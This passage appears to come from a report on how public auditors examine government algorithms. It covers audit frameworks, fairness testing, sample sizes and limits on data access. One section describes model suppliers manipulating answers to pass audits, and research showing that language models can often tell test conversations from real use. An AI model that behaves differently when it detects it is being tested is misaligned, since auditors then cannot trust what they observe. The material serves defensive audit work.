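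An auditor can rerun the model on old inputs and compare the results with the scores in the agency's log. This requires the old version of the model, its inputs and software that behaves the same way as the original. Suppose the auditor reruns 100,000 claims and gets the logged score for 99,000 of them. The other 1,000 may differ because the agency switched versions halfway through the month, or because staff later corrected some of the inputs. The auditor has to find out why they differ, since somebody could also have altered the scores.

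Retraining the model is more demanding than rerunning it. The auditor starts from the training data and code and checks whether they produce the same model. Training often involves random choices, so a retrained model can differ slightly from the original even if nothing is wrong, and the auditor should decide beforehand how large a difference is acceptable. A successful rerun or retraining confirms that the agency described its model accurately, but it doesn't show that the model is good.

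An auditor judging a model first needs to know whether its test results are trustworthy. The auditor can check whether the training and test data overlap by searching for the same claim numbers in both. For example, a supplier might tell an agency that its model was 83 per cent accurate on 10,000 test claims, and the auditor might find that 2,000 of these were also in the training data. If the model was right on 95 per cent of those 2,000 claims but only 80 per cent of the 8,000 new ones, the agency should expect 80 per cent accuracy in practice. The same person may also appear in both sets under different claims, so a careful auditor searches for people too.

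The Norwegian auditors also asked whether developers had compared their model with other methods. An auditor with the data can make that comparison. The benefits agency's model finds 1,000 fraudulent claims, far more than random checks would. If a checklist of five simple rules would find 950 with the same number of checks, the model adds only 50, and parliament may reasonably ask whether these justify the cost of a system that caseworkers can't explain. Agencies have little reason to volunteer this comparison once they have paid for the complex model.

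Equal treatment is harder to test, because people disagree about what it means. The Norwegian auditors preferred to compare error rates between groups, since this is easy to calculate and to relate to the law. They also described counterfactual tests, where the auditor changes only one characteristic, such as a person's sex, and reruns the model. These tests can show whether sex itself affects the score, but other variables, such as vocational education, may also carry information about sex. For this reason, the auditors did not accept that a model is fair just because it leaves out legally protected characteristics.

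The Norwegian auditors rated how far the project met each requirement as low, medium or high, counted these ratings as 0, 0.5 and 1, and averaged them into a percentage for each ethical principle. This makes projects easier to compare, but an average can hide a serious failure. A project with nine high ratings and one low rating would score 90 per cent, even if the low rating was for unlawful discrimination.

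### The Dutch framework and the audit of nine algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit, one of the five offices behind the white paper, also developed its own framework. *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government* explains that the framework covers simple rule-based systems as well as machine learning. This is sensible, because a fixed rule can also send a fine to the wrong person or deny someone a benefit.

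Dutch public concern about algorithms grew after a court in The Hague ruled that SyRI, a government fraud detection system, breached European law. *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms* describes this as part of the background to the Netherlands Court of Audit's work. The government had no set of basic requirements for algorithms, so the Court of Audit drew one up in consultation with many government organisations, tried it out on three algorithms, and published it in *Understanding algorithms* (2021). The requirements cover governance and accountability, the model and its data, privacy, IT general controls, and ethics. The Court of Audit's main criticism at that stage was that the government developed algorithms around its own interests rather than those of citizens.

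For *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the court used a risk analysis to select nine algorithms from nine organisations. Some only supported staff, for example by helping to send traffic fines to the right address. Others partly automated decisions, such as awarding housing benefit. The court announced in *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) that six of the nine did not meet all the basic requirements. Because the court had looked for risky cases, this doesn't mean that two-thirds of all Dutch government algorithms would fail.

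The six fell short in different ways, including poor control over an algorithm's performance and risks of bias, data leaks and unauthorised access. The office responsible for identity data used an outside developer's algorithm to help assess passport photographs, but could not check its results independently. The police had not checked for bias in an algorithm that predicts where and when incidents are likely.

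Auditors could establish much of this without examining a model. They can learn from contracts and interviews that an office can't verify its supplier's work, and from the files that a bias check is missing. Checking staff access requires technical evidence, but this comes from user accounts and system settings. Auditors compare the people who can change an algorithm or see its data with those whose jobs require it.

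The 2022 audit is therefore weaker support for technical access than it might seem. It covered individual algorithms in more depth than a survey could, but its findings on passport photographs and the police are about missing controls. To find out whether the photograph algorithm rejects some groups more often, auditors would need its results for many photographs and a reliable judgement of which ones were good enough. For the police algorithm, they would need the predictions, the crime records behind them and information on where officers had patrolled, because police record more crime where they look for it.

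The court also warned that withdrawing an algorithm carries risks. The Dutch Social Insurance Bank stopped using one that assessed applications for personal care budgets, which left staff with more manual work and fewer warnings of possible misuse. An auditor who finds an error should therefore compare the system with whatever would replace it.

### Tracing a difference in error rates to its cause

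Once an auditor has found that a model makes more mistakes about one group, the agency needs to know why. An invented example shows how data and code help. Suppose a housing agency uses a model to select claims for fraud checks. Auditors draw a random sample of claims, have caseworkers check all of them, and end up with 1,000 honest claimants who moved to the country in the past five years and 1,000 honest claimants who have lived there longer. The model flagged 150 of the recent arrivals and 60 of the others, so its false positive rates are:

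- recent arrivals: 150 / 1,000 = 15 per cent
- longer-term residents: 60 / 1,000 = 6 per cent

With groups of this size, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about one percentage point, so a gap of nine points must have another cause.

The auditors start with the code and find that when a claimant leaves a previous employer's tax number blank, the software changes the blank to a zero. The model then treats the zero as a false number and raises the risk score. Recent arrivals often have no previous employer in the country, so this happens to them much more often. The auditors correct the line of code, rerun the model on the same 2,000 people and find that it now flags 80 recent arrivals and 55 others.

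The programming error explains most but not all of the difference, so the auditors examine the training data. Investigators had checked 30 per cent of claims from recent arrivals and 10 per cent of other claims. If 20 in every 1,000 claims were fraudulent in both groups, the investigators would have found about six cases per 1,000 claims among recent arrivals and two among the others. A model trained on these records would predict three times as much fraud among recent arrivals, even though the true rates were equal.

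To test this explanation, the auditors retrain the model on older claims that the agency had picked at random for checking. None of these claims are in the auditors' own sample, so the training and test data remain separate.

| Version of the model | Recent arrivals flagged | Others flagged | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the agency runs it | 150 (15%) | 60 (6%) | 9 |
| With the empty field corrected | 80 (8%) | 55 (5.5%) | 2.5 |
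| Corrected and retrained on random checks | 65 (6.5%) | 55 (5.5%) | 1 |

The last gap is small enough to be due to chance. The auditors should also check how much fraud each version detects, because a model that never flagged anyone would have no false positives but would also detect no fraud.

Without the code and training data, the auditors could still have measured the gap between 15 and 6 per cent, and they might have discovered the effect of the empty field by trying different inputs. But they could not have discovered from the model's outputs that investigators had checked recent arrivals three times as often. The agency needs to know about both causes because they require different fixes. It can fix the empty field problem in an afternoon, but correcting for the uneven checks requires new data and perhaps a change in how investigators choose their cases. If the agency only raised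 the score at which the model flags recent arrivals, it would conceal both problems.

### White-box access to large models

Many public-sector models have only a few dozen variables, and an auditor can read their parameters directly. Neural networks can have billions of parameters, none of which means much on its own. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need access to the inside of these systems too, along with contextual information.

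They first argue that auditors who can only submit inputs must guess which ones matter, because there are far too many to try. Testing can reveal failures but can't prove that there are no others. Auditors who see only the final output also can't test the parts of a system separately. A chatbot, for example, may give harmless answers only because a filter blocks the harmful ones. And a developer who knows the auditor's tests can adjust the system to pass them without fixing the underlying problem.

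Asking an AI system for its reasons doesn't help much. Casper and colleagues cite research in which language models' explanations of their decisions tended not to match how the models had reached them.

White-box access makes other methods possible. Auditors can use gradients, which measure how the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly, to search for an input that makes the system fail. Without gradients, this search would be largely trial and error. Auditors can also train a model further on a few examples. Developers often train a model to stop showing some harmful ability, and further training can reveal whether the ability is still there.

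Auditors can also study what a model represents internally. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. With black-box access, an auditor can compare its answers to conservative and liberal users, but an untested question might still bring out bias. With white-box access, the auditor can train a simpler program to guess the user's politics from the chatbot's internal activity. If the program fails, the chatbot is less likely to be using that information. This is stronger evidence than a set of unbiased answers, but it isn't proof, because a better program might succeed.

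Contextual information makes all of these tests more efficient. If developers share the results of their own tests, auditors can concentrate on what the developers did not examine. An auditor who wants to train a model further can use code and settings that may have taken the developers weeks to get right.

Developers have an interest in disputing this. Casper and colleagues note that Google, while lobbying the European Union over its AI law in 2021, said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance, such as testing inputs and outputs, than direct access to source code. They call the claim unsubstantiated. However, they reviewed methods and did not compare what teams of auditors found with different levels of access. They show that white-box access lets auditors do more, but not how often the extra work would change a public audit's conclusion.

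The value of examining a model directly probably depends on the system. Much of the evidence for doing so concerns attacks, in which somebody searches for an input that makes a system fail. The Norwegian auditors did not assess whether the four AI systems they examined had security built in, partly because none of the systems faced new, AI-specific threats such as manipulated training data. The auditors would have learned little from gradient-based attacks, which would be more useful for testing a chatbot that anyone can use and that has access to confidential records.

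For simple models, the case for white-box access needs no advanced methods. The OxRec inspectors found the wrong drug parameter by comparing two numbers.

### Costs and limits

The Dutch inspectors spent ten months on the probation service. They listed seven algorithms and examined four in detail, all fairly simple and with published formulas. No audit office could examine every government model this closely, so auditors still need governance audits to help them choose which models to examine. But some technical tests are quick. An auditor who has the code and a clear specification may need only days to compare their parameters, and the OxRec case suggests that this is worth doing even for a formula that researchers have validated.

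Frequent changes are a bigger problem. The errors in OxRec lasted seven years, so auditors examining it at any time in that period would have found them, but results for a model that an agency retrains every week soon go out of date. Auditors can partly solve this by examining how the agency approves changes and by having it run each new version on a fixed set of test cases. They must keep those cases secret from the developers, who could otherwise tune the model to them.

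Auditors also learn little from code and data about how people use a score. Probation officers' own assessments matched OxRec's in 78 per cent of cases, but the inspectors could not tell from the figures how often officers had deferred to OxRec. They suspected that officers might defer too readily, partly because of evidence outside the source code, a training podcast in which the service told officers that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin.

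Large language models are the hardest case. The inspectors could calculate OxRec's result for every possible combination of answers because there were only 2.9 million. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ possible sequences of just 20 words. An auditor can't try them all, and can't yet work out from the model's parameters how it would respond to the rest. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for interpreting models are imperfect and that nobody has scaled a thorough analysis up to large ones. An auditor examining an agency's chatbot may therefore learn more from its instructions, the documents it draws on and its logs than from its parameters, and will have to judge its behaviour largely from a sample of its answers.

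## The case for testing inputs and outputs

An auditor who can't interpret a chatbot's parameters can still ask it questions and check the answers. For the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), auditors asked Charlie, the tax agency's public chatbot, six tax questions. Charlie answered two accurately, while other publicly available AI tools answered five. The auditors didn't need source code or help from a supplier, and anyone who reads the report can understand the result.

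The same approach works for the benefits agency's fraud model. The auditor submits claims, looks at the scores and compares them with what the law or the agency's own rules require. Supporters would test this way even when they could also get the code.

### Black-box access as a minimum

Auditors could ask for a model's training data, its training procedure, its structure without the parameters, or the finished model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares these options and concludes that auditors should at least have black-box access to the finished model. Models built with the same data or the same procedure can still differ in accuracy or in how they treat different groups. An auditor who studied the training data could therefore be wrong about the resulting model, whereas testing the finished model gives evidence about the system the agency uses.

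Black-box tests also work on any type of model. If the agency replaces a checklist of rules with a neural network, the auditor can submit last year's test claims again, as long as the form of the inputs and outputs hasn't changed. An audit office can therefore develop a standard test, use it at several agencies and compare the results, without its staff having to understand each model. Auditors can also test a system before launch, or in conditions that haven't occurred yet, such as a recession. Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues, in *Auditing AI*, compare this to crash-testing a car without inspecting every component.

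Suppliers also risk less with this kind of testing, because outputs reveal little about the training procedure, which Cen and Alur consider the most valuable intellectual property in a commercial system. With enough queries, someone could in theory reconstruct the whole model, so Cen and colleagues suggest that limiting the number of queries might be appropriate. However, a low limit would prevent auditors from searching for rare faults, which can take tens of thousands of tests.

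AI is easier to test this way than people are. To test a personnel department for discrimination, auditors would have to ask everyone involved to assess invented applications, and the staff could hide their true preferences. A model can score thousands of applications with little effort. Research from 2025 and 2026 shows that Cen and Alur are too optimistic when they write that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. They themselves list manipulation among the open problems.

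They call black-box access a minimum, and much of their paper is about when auditors need more. They treat an audit as a hypothesis test: the auditor starts with a presumption and asks whether the evidence is strong enough to reject it. If the auditor presumes that a system complies, the burden of proof is on the auditor and the supplier does best by handing over as little as possible, whereas presuming that it does not comply gives the supplier a reason to provide evidence.

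A New York City law requires a yearly bias audit of software used in hiring. The city's rules call for enough data to make the result "statistically significant" but don't specify whether the auditor should start by presuming that the software is fair or that it is biased. An auditor who presumes that it is fair can find significant evidence of bias but never of fairness.

Once the auditor has settled the presumption, the criterion and the acceptable risk of error, they can use statistics to determine whether outputs are enough. Outputs may well be enough for the New York law, because it concerns the rates at which software selects people from different groups, but the auditor would still have to know what kinds of people apply. The auditor needs other information to find out why the software rejected a particular person or whether its developers followed good practice.

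### Designing a test

A test starts with a narrow question, such as whether the benefits model flags women more often than men with identical claims. The auditor should set the criterion before seeing any results, because afterwards it is tempting to pick one that the model passes or fails.

The auditor also needs test cases. A random sample of real claims shows how the model treats the people who apply, while invented claims can cover situations that seldom occur. New York's rules allow invented data only where there isn't enough historical data. That makes sense for estimating rates but would be too strict for an auditor looking for faults. Many tests also need a correct answer for each case. Tax law provides the answers for Charlie, but for a fraud model somebody has to investigate the claims, which usually costs far more than running the test.

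The auditor then submits the cases to the version in use, with the same settings. For a chatbot, the settings include the agency's standing instructions, any filters and the "temperature", which controls how much the answers vary. The auditor compares the outputs with the criterion and records the date, version, settings, exact inputs and complete outputs so that a colleague can repeat the test.

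The counterfactual tests that the Norwegian auditors described are also called paired tests. Suppose the auditor takes 500 claims and submits each one once as a woman's and once as a man's:

| | Flagged as a man's claim | Not flagged as a man's claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged as a woman's claim** | 20 | 18 |
| **Not flagged as a woman's claim** | 4 | 458 |

Sex changed the outcome of 22 claims, against women in 18 and in their favour in 4. If the model always gives the same score to the same input, even one such claim proves that sex can affect the result. Chance would produce such an uneven split less than once in 200 times, which shows that the effect mostly works against women.

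Paired tests apply the principle that similar people should get similar results, which Cen and Alur include among their examples of audit criteria. Mathematically, the difference between two people's scores must not exceed a fixed multiple of the difference between the people. If the law forbids considering sex, two versions of a claim that differ only in recorded sex count as identical, and their scores should be equal. For most other pairs, somebody has to decide how similar the two people are. The auditor must also avoid creating impossible cases, such as a man who has just given birth. A test that changes only the recorded sex misses the effect of any variables that act as stand-ins for it.

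Auditors can send test cases through a programming interface, write programs that pose as users, or recruit real users to record what they see. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021), written mainly for regulators of social media, covers all three methods. Using a programming interface is quick, but it may bypass the website, the filters and the staff who handle the results. Programs that pose as users test more of the service, but they only roughly imitate real users.

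Public auditors already test systems with invented applicants. *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (Bagdoyan, 2025) describes how GAO made up 20 people and applied, as ordinary consumers would, for subsidised health insurance through a federal marketplace, which automatically checks applicants' details against government records. In September 2025, 18 of the 20 still had cover, which cost more than $10,000 a month in subsidies. GAO doesn't describe the system as AI, but auditors could use the same method to test an AI system that decides on applications. Such tests can cost public money and create false records, so auditors need clear legal authority and a plan for removing the invented people afterwards.

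Auditors need to put the same question to a chatbot several times, because its answers may vary. Suppose a chatbot gets a question about sick pay wrong 20 per cent of the time. An auditor who asks once will probably miss the error, but one who asks ten times has an 89 per cent chance of seeing at least one wrong answer. In a paired test, the auditor has to run both versions several times, since two answers may differ even if the attribute being tested has no effect.

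### How many tests are enough

If a system fails in a share *p* of cases, the chance that *n* independent tests all find no fault is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a fault rate of 1 per cent, the chance that 300 tests all find no fault is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. An auditor who runs 300 tests and finds no fault can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the fault rate is below about 1 per cent.

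That may sound reassuring, but for the benefits agency, 1 per cent is 1,000 claims a year. Rarer faults take many more tests to find:

| Fault occurs once in | Claims affected per year | Chance that 300 tests find it | Tests for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cases | 1,000 | 95% | about 300 |
| 1,000 cases | 100 | 26% | about 3,000 |
| 10,000 cases | 10 | 3% | about 30,000 |

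A computer can easily run 30,000 tests, but if a caseworker needs five minutes to check each result, the checking takes 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. Auditors can realistically search for such rare faults only where a computer can detect a wrong output, for example by comparing a payment with a fixed formula.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and representative. An auditor who asks each of 30 questions in ten wordings has run 300 tests but learned about only 30 questions. If only 30 of 300 test claims come from single parents, finding no faults among them shows only that the fault rate for single parents is below about 10 per cent. An auditor also cannot dismiss a single fault as bad luck, because one fault in 300 tests raises the upper limit on the fault rate from 1 to about 1.6 per cent.

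Auditors can find a fault with far fewer tests if they know which cases it is likely to affect. Suppose a fault affects one claim in 10,000, and only claims from people with a foreign address, which make up 1 per cent of the total. Within that group it affects one claim in 100, so 300 tests on the group would probably find it. Auditors might identify such a group from complaints or by looking at the code. However, they can't present the fault rate in this group as the rate for all claims.

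Cen and Alur note that testing for many things at once creates false alarms. If an auditor runs 20 independent tests, one for each attribute, and each has a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent. The auditor should confirm a surprising result on new cases before reporting it.

By these standards, the Canadian test of Charlie was tiny. Even if the six questions had been a random sample of taxpayers' questions, two correct answers would be consistent with an accuracy anywhere from about 4 to 78 per cent. The test does show that Charlie got some ordinary tax questions wrong, which was reason enough for a larger test.

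### Systems that behave differently under test

All these calculations assume that the auditor sees the system's normal behaviour. An agency or supplier that knows which cases are tests can answer them differently, and it may not have to change many answers. Suppose an auditor submits 200 women's claims and 200 men's and allows a gap of up to five percentage points between the shares flagged. The model flags 22 women (11 per cent) and 10 men (5 per cent). The gap is six points, so the model should fail. If the supplier changes the answers for two of the flagged women to "not flagged", the gap falls to five points and the model passes.

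Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, prove how few changes are enough in general and propose a defence. The auditor and the supplier agree on a large set of cases, and the supplier commits to an answer for each. The auditor then retrieves the answers to a random selection of cases, using encryption that hides the selection from the supplier. The auditor also includes some check cases for which it already knows the system's normal answer from another source.

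In one of their scenarios, the auditor hides 400 tests among 2,000 cases and has five check cases, each with an 80 per cent chance of going unrecognised. To hide an excess gap of one point and be 95 per cent sure of passing, the supplier would have to change about 220 answers instead of two. By their formulas, this raises the auditor's chance of catching the supplier from about 2 to 37 per cent, so the supplier would still probably escape detection. A supplier willing to take a greater risk of failing the audit could change fewer answers. The method did worst where one group was small. On a set of social media posts in which the smaller group made up 8 per cent, the chance of detection remained very low even with 50 check cases.

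Well-known test data offer little protection. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) shows that a company that knows what the auditor expects can always choose answers that look both fair and plausible. The paper recommends that auditors keep their own labelled cases secret, but in experiments with census data and photographs of celebrities, simulated companies could still hide gaps of 10 to 20 points between groups. Using up to 5,000 cases eliminated the problem in only one of four settings, which was recognising smiles. Where honest models often make mistakes, an auditor can't easily tell a manipulated answer from an ordinary error.

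Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and simulations in which the company sets out to cheat. The real examples mostly involve commercial platforms. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for fraudulent advertisements, then deleted the ones those searches would find. A government agency has less to gain from such tricks, though a supplier that hopes to renew its contract may be tempted.

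Public auditors have a simpler remedy than encryption, because they can often ask for a sample of real decisions made before anyone knew about the audit. If the model flagged 50 claims in March and the same version gives them low scores during the test, the agency needs to explain the difference. Undercover tests like GAO's also help, because the system's operators don't know which applicants are fictitious.

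A language model, unlike a simple risk formula, may recognise a test even if nobody intends to cheat. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. When one record of each kind is compared, the models' scores would rank the test record as more test-like 76 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Within each company's range, the newest model did best. The study measured whether models can tell the difference when asked, not whether they then behave differently. Even so, auditors have good reason to use questions that citizens really typed, and to compare the answers with those in the agency's logs.

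### Testing the wrong version

A supplier might also run a different model from the one it claims to, perhaps a cheaper one. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested whether outsiders could tell language models from compressed versions of the same models, which store their parameters less precisely and cost less to run. Programs trained on 10,000 samples of text from each version identified the right one only about 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Earlier research had reached about 98 per cent for entirely different models, so an auditor might miss a switch to a compressed version even if it could detect a switch to another model.

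Auditors can't reliably identify a model by asking it. Cai and colleagues found that models' answers often gave the correct family and developer but rarely the exact size or whether the model was compressed, and a supplier can instruct a model to give a false name. The probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word are better evidence, if the supplier provides them. Secure hardware could prove which model produced an answer, but the supplier would have to install it.

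Versions can also change without notice, as the algorithm did during a 2020 study of political polarisation on Facebook that Godinot and colleagues mention. The auditor needs a reliable version identifier for each test and each real decision. A version number is only a label, so a checksum is better. This is a code calculated from the model file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. If the agency logs the checksum with every decision, the auditor can establish which decisions the test results apply to. The log should also cover settings and instructions, since editing a chatbot's instructions can greatly change its behaviour even if the model file stays the same.

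### Unrealistic test cases

Honest tests of the right version can still mislead if the cases are unlike real ones. One example comes from the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's work on the tax agency's human staff. The auditors made 167 calls asking general questions about taxes and benefits. They also listened to a representative sample of 153 recorded calls from the public. The table gives the share of accurate answers.

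| Subject | Auditors' own calls | Recorded calls, general questions | Recorded calls about a caller's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 50% | 93% |
| Benefits | 56% | 89% | 98% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 80% | 71% |

For individual taxes, the result could be 17, 50 or 93 per cent, depending on which calls an auditor counts. Only around a fifth of the calls that staff answered were about general questions, and many callers needed help with the agency's website. If the sample had the same mix, each figure for recorded general questions would be based on about ten calls, so the gap between 17 and 50 per cent is uncertain.

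The auditors' calls were still useful because they showed that people with general tax questions often got wrong answers, which an average over all calls would have hidden. But a reader who took 17 per cent as the accuracy of the whole service would be badly misled. An auditor can use a sample of real cases to work out how common each type of question is and weight the test results accordingly. For a fraud model, the equivalent is a random sample of actual claims, including those the model didn't flag.

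### Finding the cause

Outputs can show that a system treats people differently, but they seldom show why, as in the housing agency example. Casper and colleagues argue for deeper access partly for this reason, and Cen and Alur agree that deeper access can reveal more about how to fix a problem.

Cen and Alur also describe how, around 2017, part of Facebook's news feed algorithm gave emoji reactions five times the weight of "likes" when ranking posts. The company's data scientists later found that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An outsider who tested the feed might have noticed more angry posts, but the weights were in the training procedure. An auditor who had seen the weights could have asked the company to justify them.

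Some causes are hard to find even with more access. *Adversarial Multiplicity (2026)* considers a developer who edits a model's parameters by hand. An auditor could find the edit with the code and training data together, but not with queries alone. If the developer instead trains many models and quietly picks the one that suits it, the auditor could retrain that model from the same code and data and find nothing wrong. To detect this, the auditor would also need the developer's plan for choosing between models, filed in advance.

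An auditor who only wants to know whether a chatbot gives correct tax advice can test its answers without seeing the code, the training data or the developers' reasons for their decisions. If the answers are wrong, the agency can look for the cause itself, and the auditor can repeat the test to see whether the agency has fixed the problem. The auditor needs the other information when the agency can't find the cause, or when parliament wants to know who was responsible.

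## The case for limiting what auditors may see

People who favour limited access say an auditor should first state the question that the audit must answer, then get only the information needed to answer it. For example, an auditor who checks a chatbot's tax advice does not need to see its users' tax records. Privacy regulators, agencies and suppliers each have their own reasons for wanting this limit.

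### Personal records can leak

Audit offices can lose the data they collect. In January 2021, the Washington State Auditor's Office learned of a break-in at Accellion, whose service it used to transfer files that state agencies and local governments had sent it for audits. The office explained in *Frequently asked questions regarding a data breach at SAO’s third-party service provider* (2021) that some of the files concerned people who had received unemployment benefits since 2017, and might include their Social Security numbers and bank account details. In *Notification of Data Security Incident*, the office's lawyers, Friedberg and McLean (2021), told the state's attorney general that the office had notified about 1.3 million people and had then found another 120,520 in files from other public bodies. Some of those files contained health information.

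GeekWire, citing the Seattle Times, reported that the auditor had collected the unemployment data to investigate how the state lost $600 million to fraudulent claims. Parliaments and the public want auditors to answer questions like this, but the claimants had no say in whether the auditor collected their data. Their details would not have been in Accellion's system if the auditor had analysed them at the employment agency.

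Privacy law also supports limiting what auditors see. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) notes that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits personal data to what is necessary for a given purpose, a principle known as data minimisation. An auditor of the benefits agency's model, for example, can compare false positive rates for single parents and other claimants without seeing names, addresses or bank accounts. The auditor needs to know only whether each claimant is a single parent, whether the model flagged them and whether their claim was honest.

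### Fraudsters can exploit published rules

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to flag suspicious requests for advances of Universal Credit, a welfare benefit. If fraudsters knew which details raised the risk score, they could change those details in their applications. The UK Information Commissioner, who regulates data protection and freedom of information, has accepted this kind of argument. The Commissioner let DWP withhold a fairness analysis of its anti-fraud measures in ICO's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2023) and details of the models in ICO's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2024).

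Both decisions concern release to the public, which is much riskier than showing the same material to an auditor who must keep it confidential. A related court case shows the difference. In 2022, Jake Hurfurt asked DWP for its privacy assessments of machine learning in its fraud intelligence service. DWP released redacted copies and, as Local Government Lawyer reports, withheld the rest because disclosure would hinder the prevention and detection of crime. In *Jake Hurfurt v Information Commissioner & Anor*, the First-tier Tribunal dismissed Hurfurt's appeal. The tribunal held copies of closed material for the case and ordered them destroyed 35 days after the decision. Auditors could handle an agency's fraud rules in much the same way.

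Agencies also disagree about how dangerous publication is. France's family benefits fund, the Cnaf, scores households to decide whose payments to check. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), a court filing by a digital rights group and other opponents of the scoring, the fund published the code of its new model on 15 January 2026, including the weight of each variable. Five days later, in a court submission, it still defended keeping the current version's code secret and did not mention the publication. The Cnaf presents the publication as part of an ethical approach. Its model looks for errors and overpayments, and people who make honest mistakes are unlikely to study the code first. Publication may do more harm when a model is aimed at organised fraud, so the French example weakens the security argument without refuting it.

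### Suppliers can lose trade secrets

Suppliers object to showing auditors their trade secrets because a secret loses its value once competitors learn it, and no court can undo the disclosure. *Procuring Algorithmic Transparency* (Rowe and Prior, 2022) discusses ShotSpotter, whose microphones and software detect gunshots for American police. The company treats its algorithms as trade secrets and does not permit independent testing. An economist who asked for its data learned that it would cost $50,000 per city studied.

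In Chicago, prosecutors used ShotSpotter evidence to charge a man with murder. The software had first classified the sound as a firecracker, and the company's analysts later changed the classification and the location. When the defence asked for the company's operating protocols, prosecutors withdrew the evidence, and they eventually dropped the case after the man had spent eleven months in jail. The record of these manual changes would probably matter more to an auditor than the code, and competitors would seem to have less reason to want it.

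Rowe and Prior accept that suppliers have strong property rights but argue that trade secret law exists partly so that people can share secrets safely. A company could hardly sell an invention if describing it to a buyer meant losing it. The law therefore allows limited disclosure under a duty of confidentiality, and an agency and its supplier can agree to that duty in the purchase contract.

### Summary statistics

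The most cautious way to give an auditor data is to share only counts, with no individual records. The agency counts how many people in each group the model flagged correctly, flagged wrongly, cleared correctly and cleared wrongly, and the auditor calculates error rates from these counts. Zaccour and colleagues describe how the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights did this in 2021 for an algorithm that looked for fraud in childcare benefits. The institute could not query the model or see the data behind it, but its analysis still served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings.

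Even totals can reveal information about one person. If one table covers 200 claimants and another covers the same people except one, the difference between them reveals that person's result. Differential privacy prevents this by adding a small random number (noise) to each count. A setting called the privacy budget, ε, controls the amount of noise, and a smaller ε means more noise and stronger protection.

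The bigger problem is what the agency adds together. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 claimants, and the model flags 100 people in each group. An agency that reports only these totals will appear to treat the groups equally. But the claimants are applying for two different benefits:

| | Group A flagged | Group B flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit X | 80 of 800 (10%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Benefit Y | 20 of 200 (10%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
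| Total | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

Among applicants for benefit X, people from group B are three times as likely to be flagged as people from group A. The total hides this because most of group B applies for benefit Y, where the model flags them half as often as group A. The table does not show whether the flags were right, but it would lead an auditor to ask, which the totals alone would not.

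Noise would not have hidden the difference. If ε is 0.5, the noise changes a count by no more than 6 in 95 per cent of cases. The 60 flags might appear as 54 to 66, or 27 to 33 per cent of the 200 claimants, which is still far above 10 per cent. The auditor could still find the problem under strong privacy protection, as long as the auditor chose the breakdown. To do so, the auditor would need to know that benefit type might matter, and there may be dozens of other variables to try. Each further split also makes the groups smaller, so the same noise distorts their percentages more.

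French campaigners faced a similar difficulty when they obtained a study by the Cnaf, the family benefits fund, of who is over-represented among the 5 per cent of households with the highest scores. The fund used the scores to check only about 1.9 per cent of households in 2021. La Quadrature du Net argues that the pattern would almost certainly be the same in this smaller group, while the fund disputes that the study is reliable. An auditor with the individual scores could settle this by counting who is in the smaller group.

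DWP's own figures also have gaps. For DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), too few of the claimants the model flagged had answered optional questions about their legally protected characteristics, so analysts could test only age and could not examine combinations. They also looked at nationality, which DWP does not count as a protected characteristic, and found that the model referred non-UK nationals more often even though those referrals were no more likely to be correct. DWP concluded that there was minimal concern about discrimination but said it would retrain the model. An auditor with the individual records could also check, for example, whether young foreign claimants fare worse than age or nationality alone would suggest.

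### Anonymised and synthetic records

An agency that does share individual records can remove identifying details, usually by deleting names, replacing claim numbers with codes and giving ages in bands. Codes can preserve a lot of evidence. If the agency replaces each bank account number with the same code every time it occurs, the auditor can see, for example, that 40 claims pay into one account without learning which account it is. But the auditor can no longer compare claimants with a register of deaths, or telephone one of them to ask what happened. Removing names also doesn't make a record fully anonymous, since a birth date and a postcode may be enough to identify someone.

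The agency may also remove variables that seem irrelevant, which can keep auditors from finding the cause of an error. In the housing agency example, the model flagged too many recent arrivals because the software mishandled an empty field for a previous employer's tax number. An auditor studying fairness would be unlikely to have asked for that field in advance. Agencies also tend to hide the variables they find most awkward. When the French fund released code for an earlier model, it masked some of the variables. La Quadrature du Net believes that one of them was the claimant's neighbourhood, because the fund had mentioned it in a letter to another public body.

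An auditor given synthetic data sees invented claims instead of real records. A program learns the patterns in the agency's claims and generates new ones with similar patterns. This offers more privacy than removing names, though Zaccour and colleagues warn that people may still be identifiable. Synthetic data also leaves out the case history, including complaints, appeals and caseworkers' decisions to overrule the score. The auditor has to trust that the invented claims preserve the differences between groups.

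### The Oxford study of limited data

Zaccour and colleagues, at the Oxford Internet Institute, tested how much these restrictions affect one of the simplest audit tasks, which is to measure whether a model treats two groups differently. They simulated two audits with public American data:

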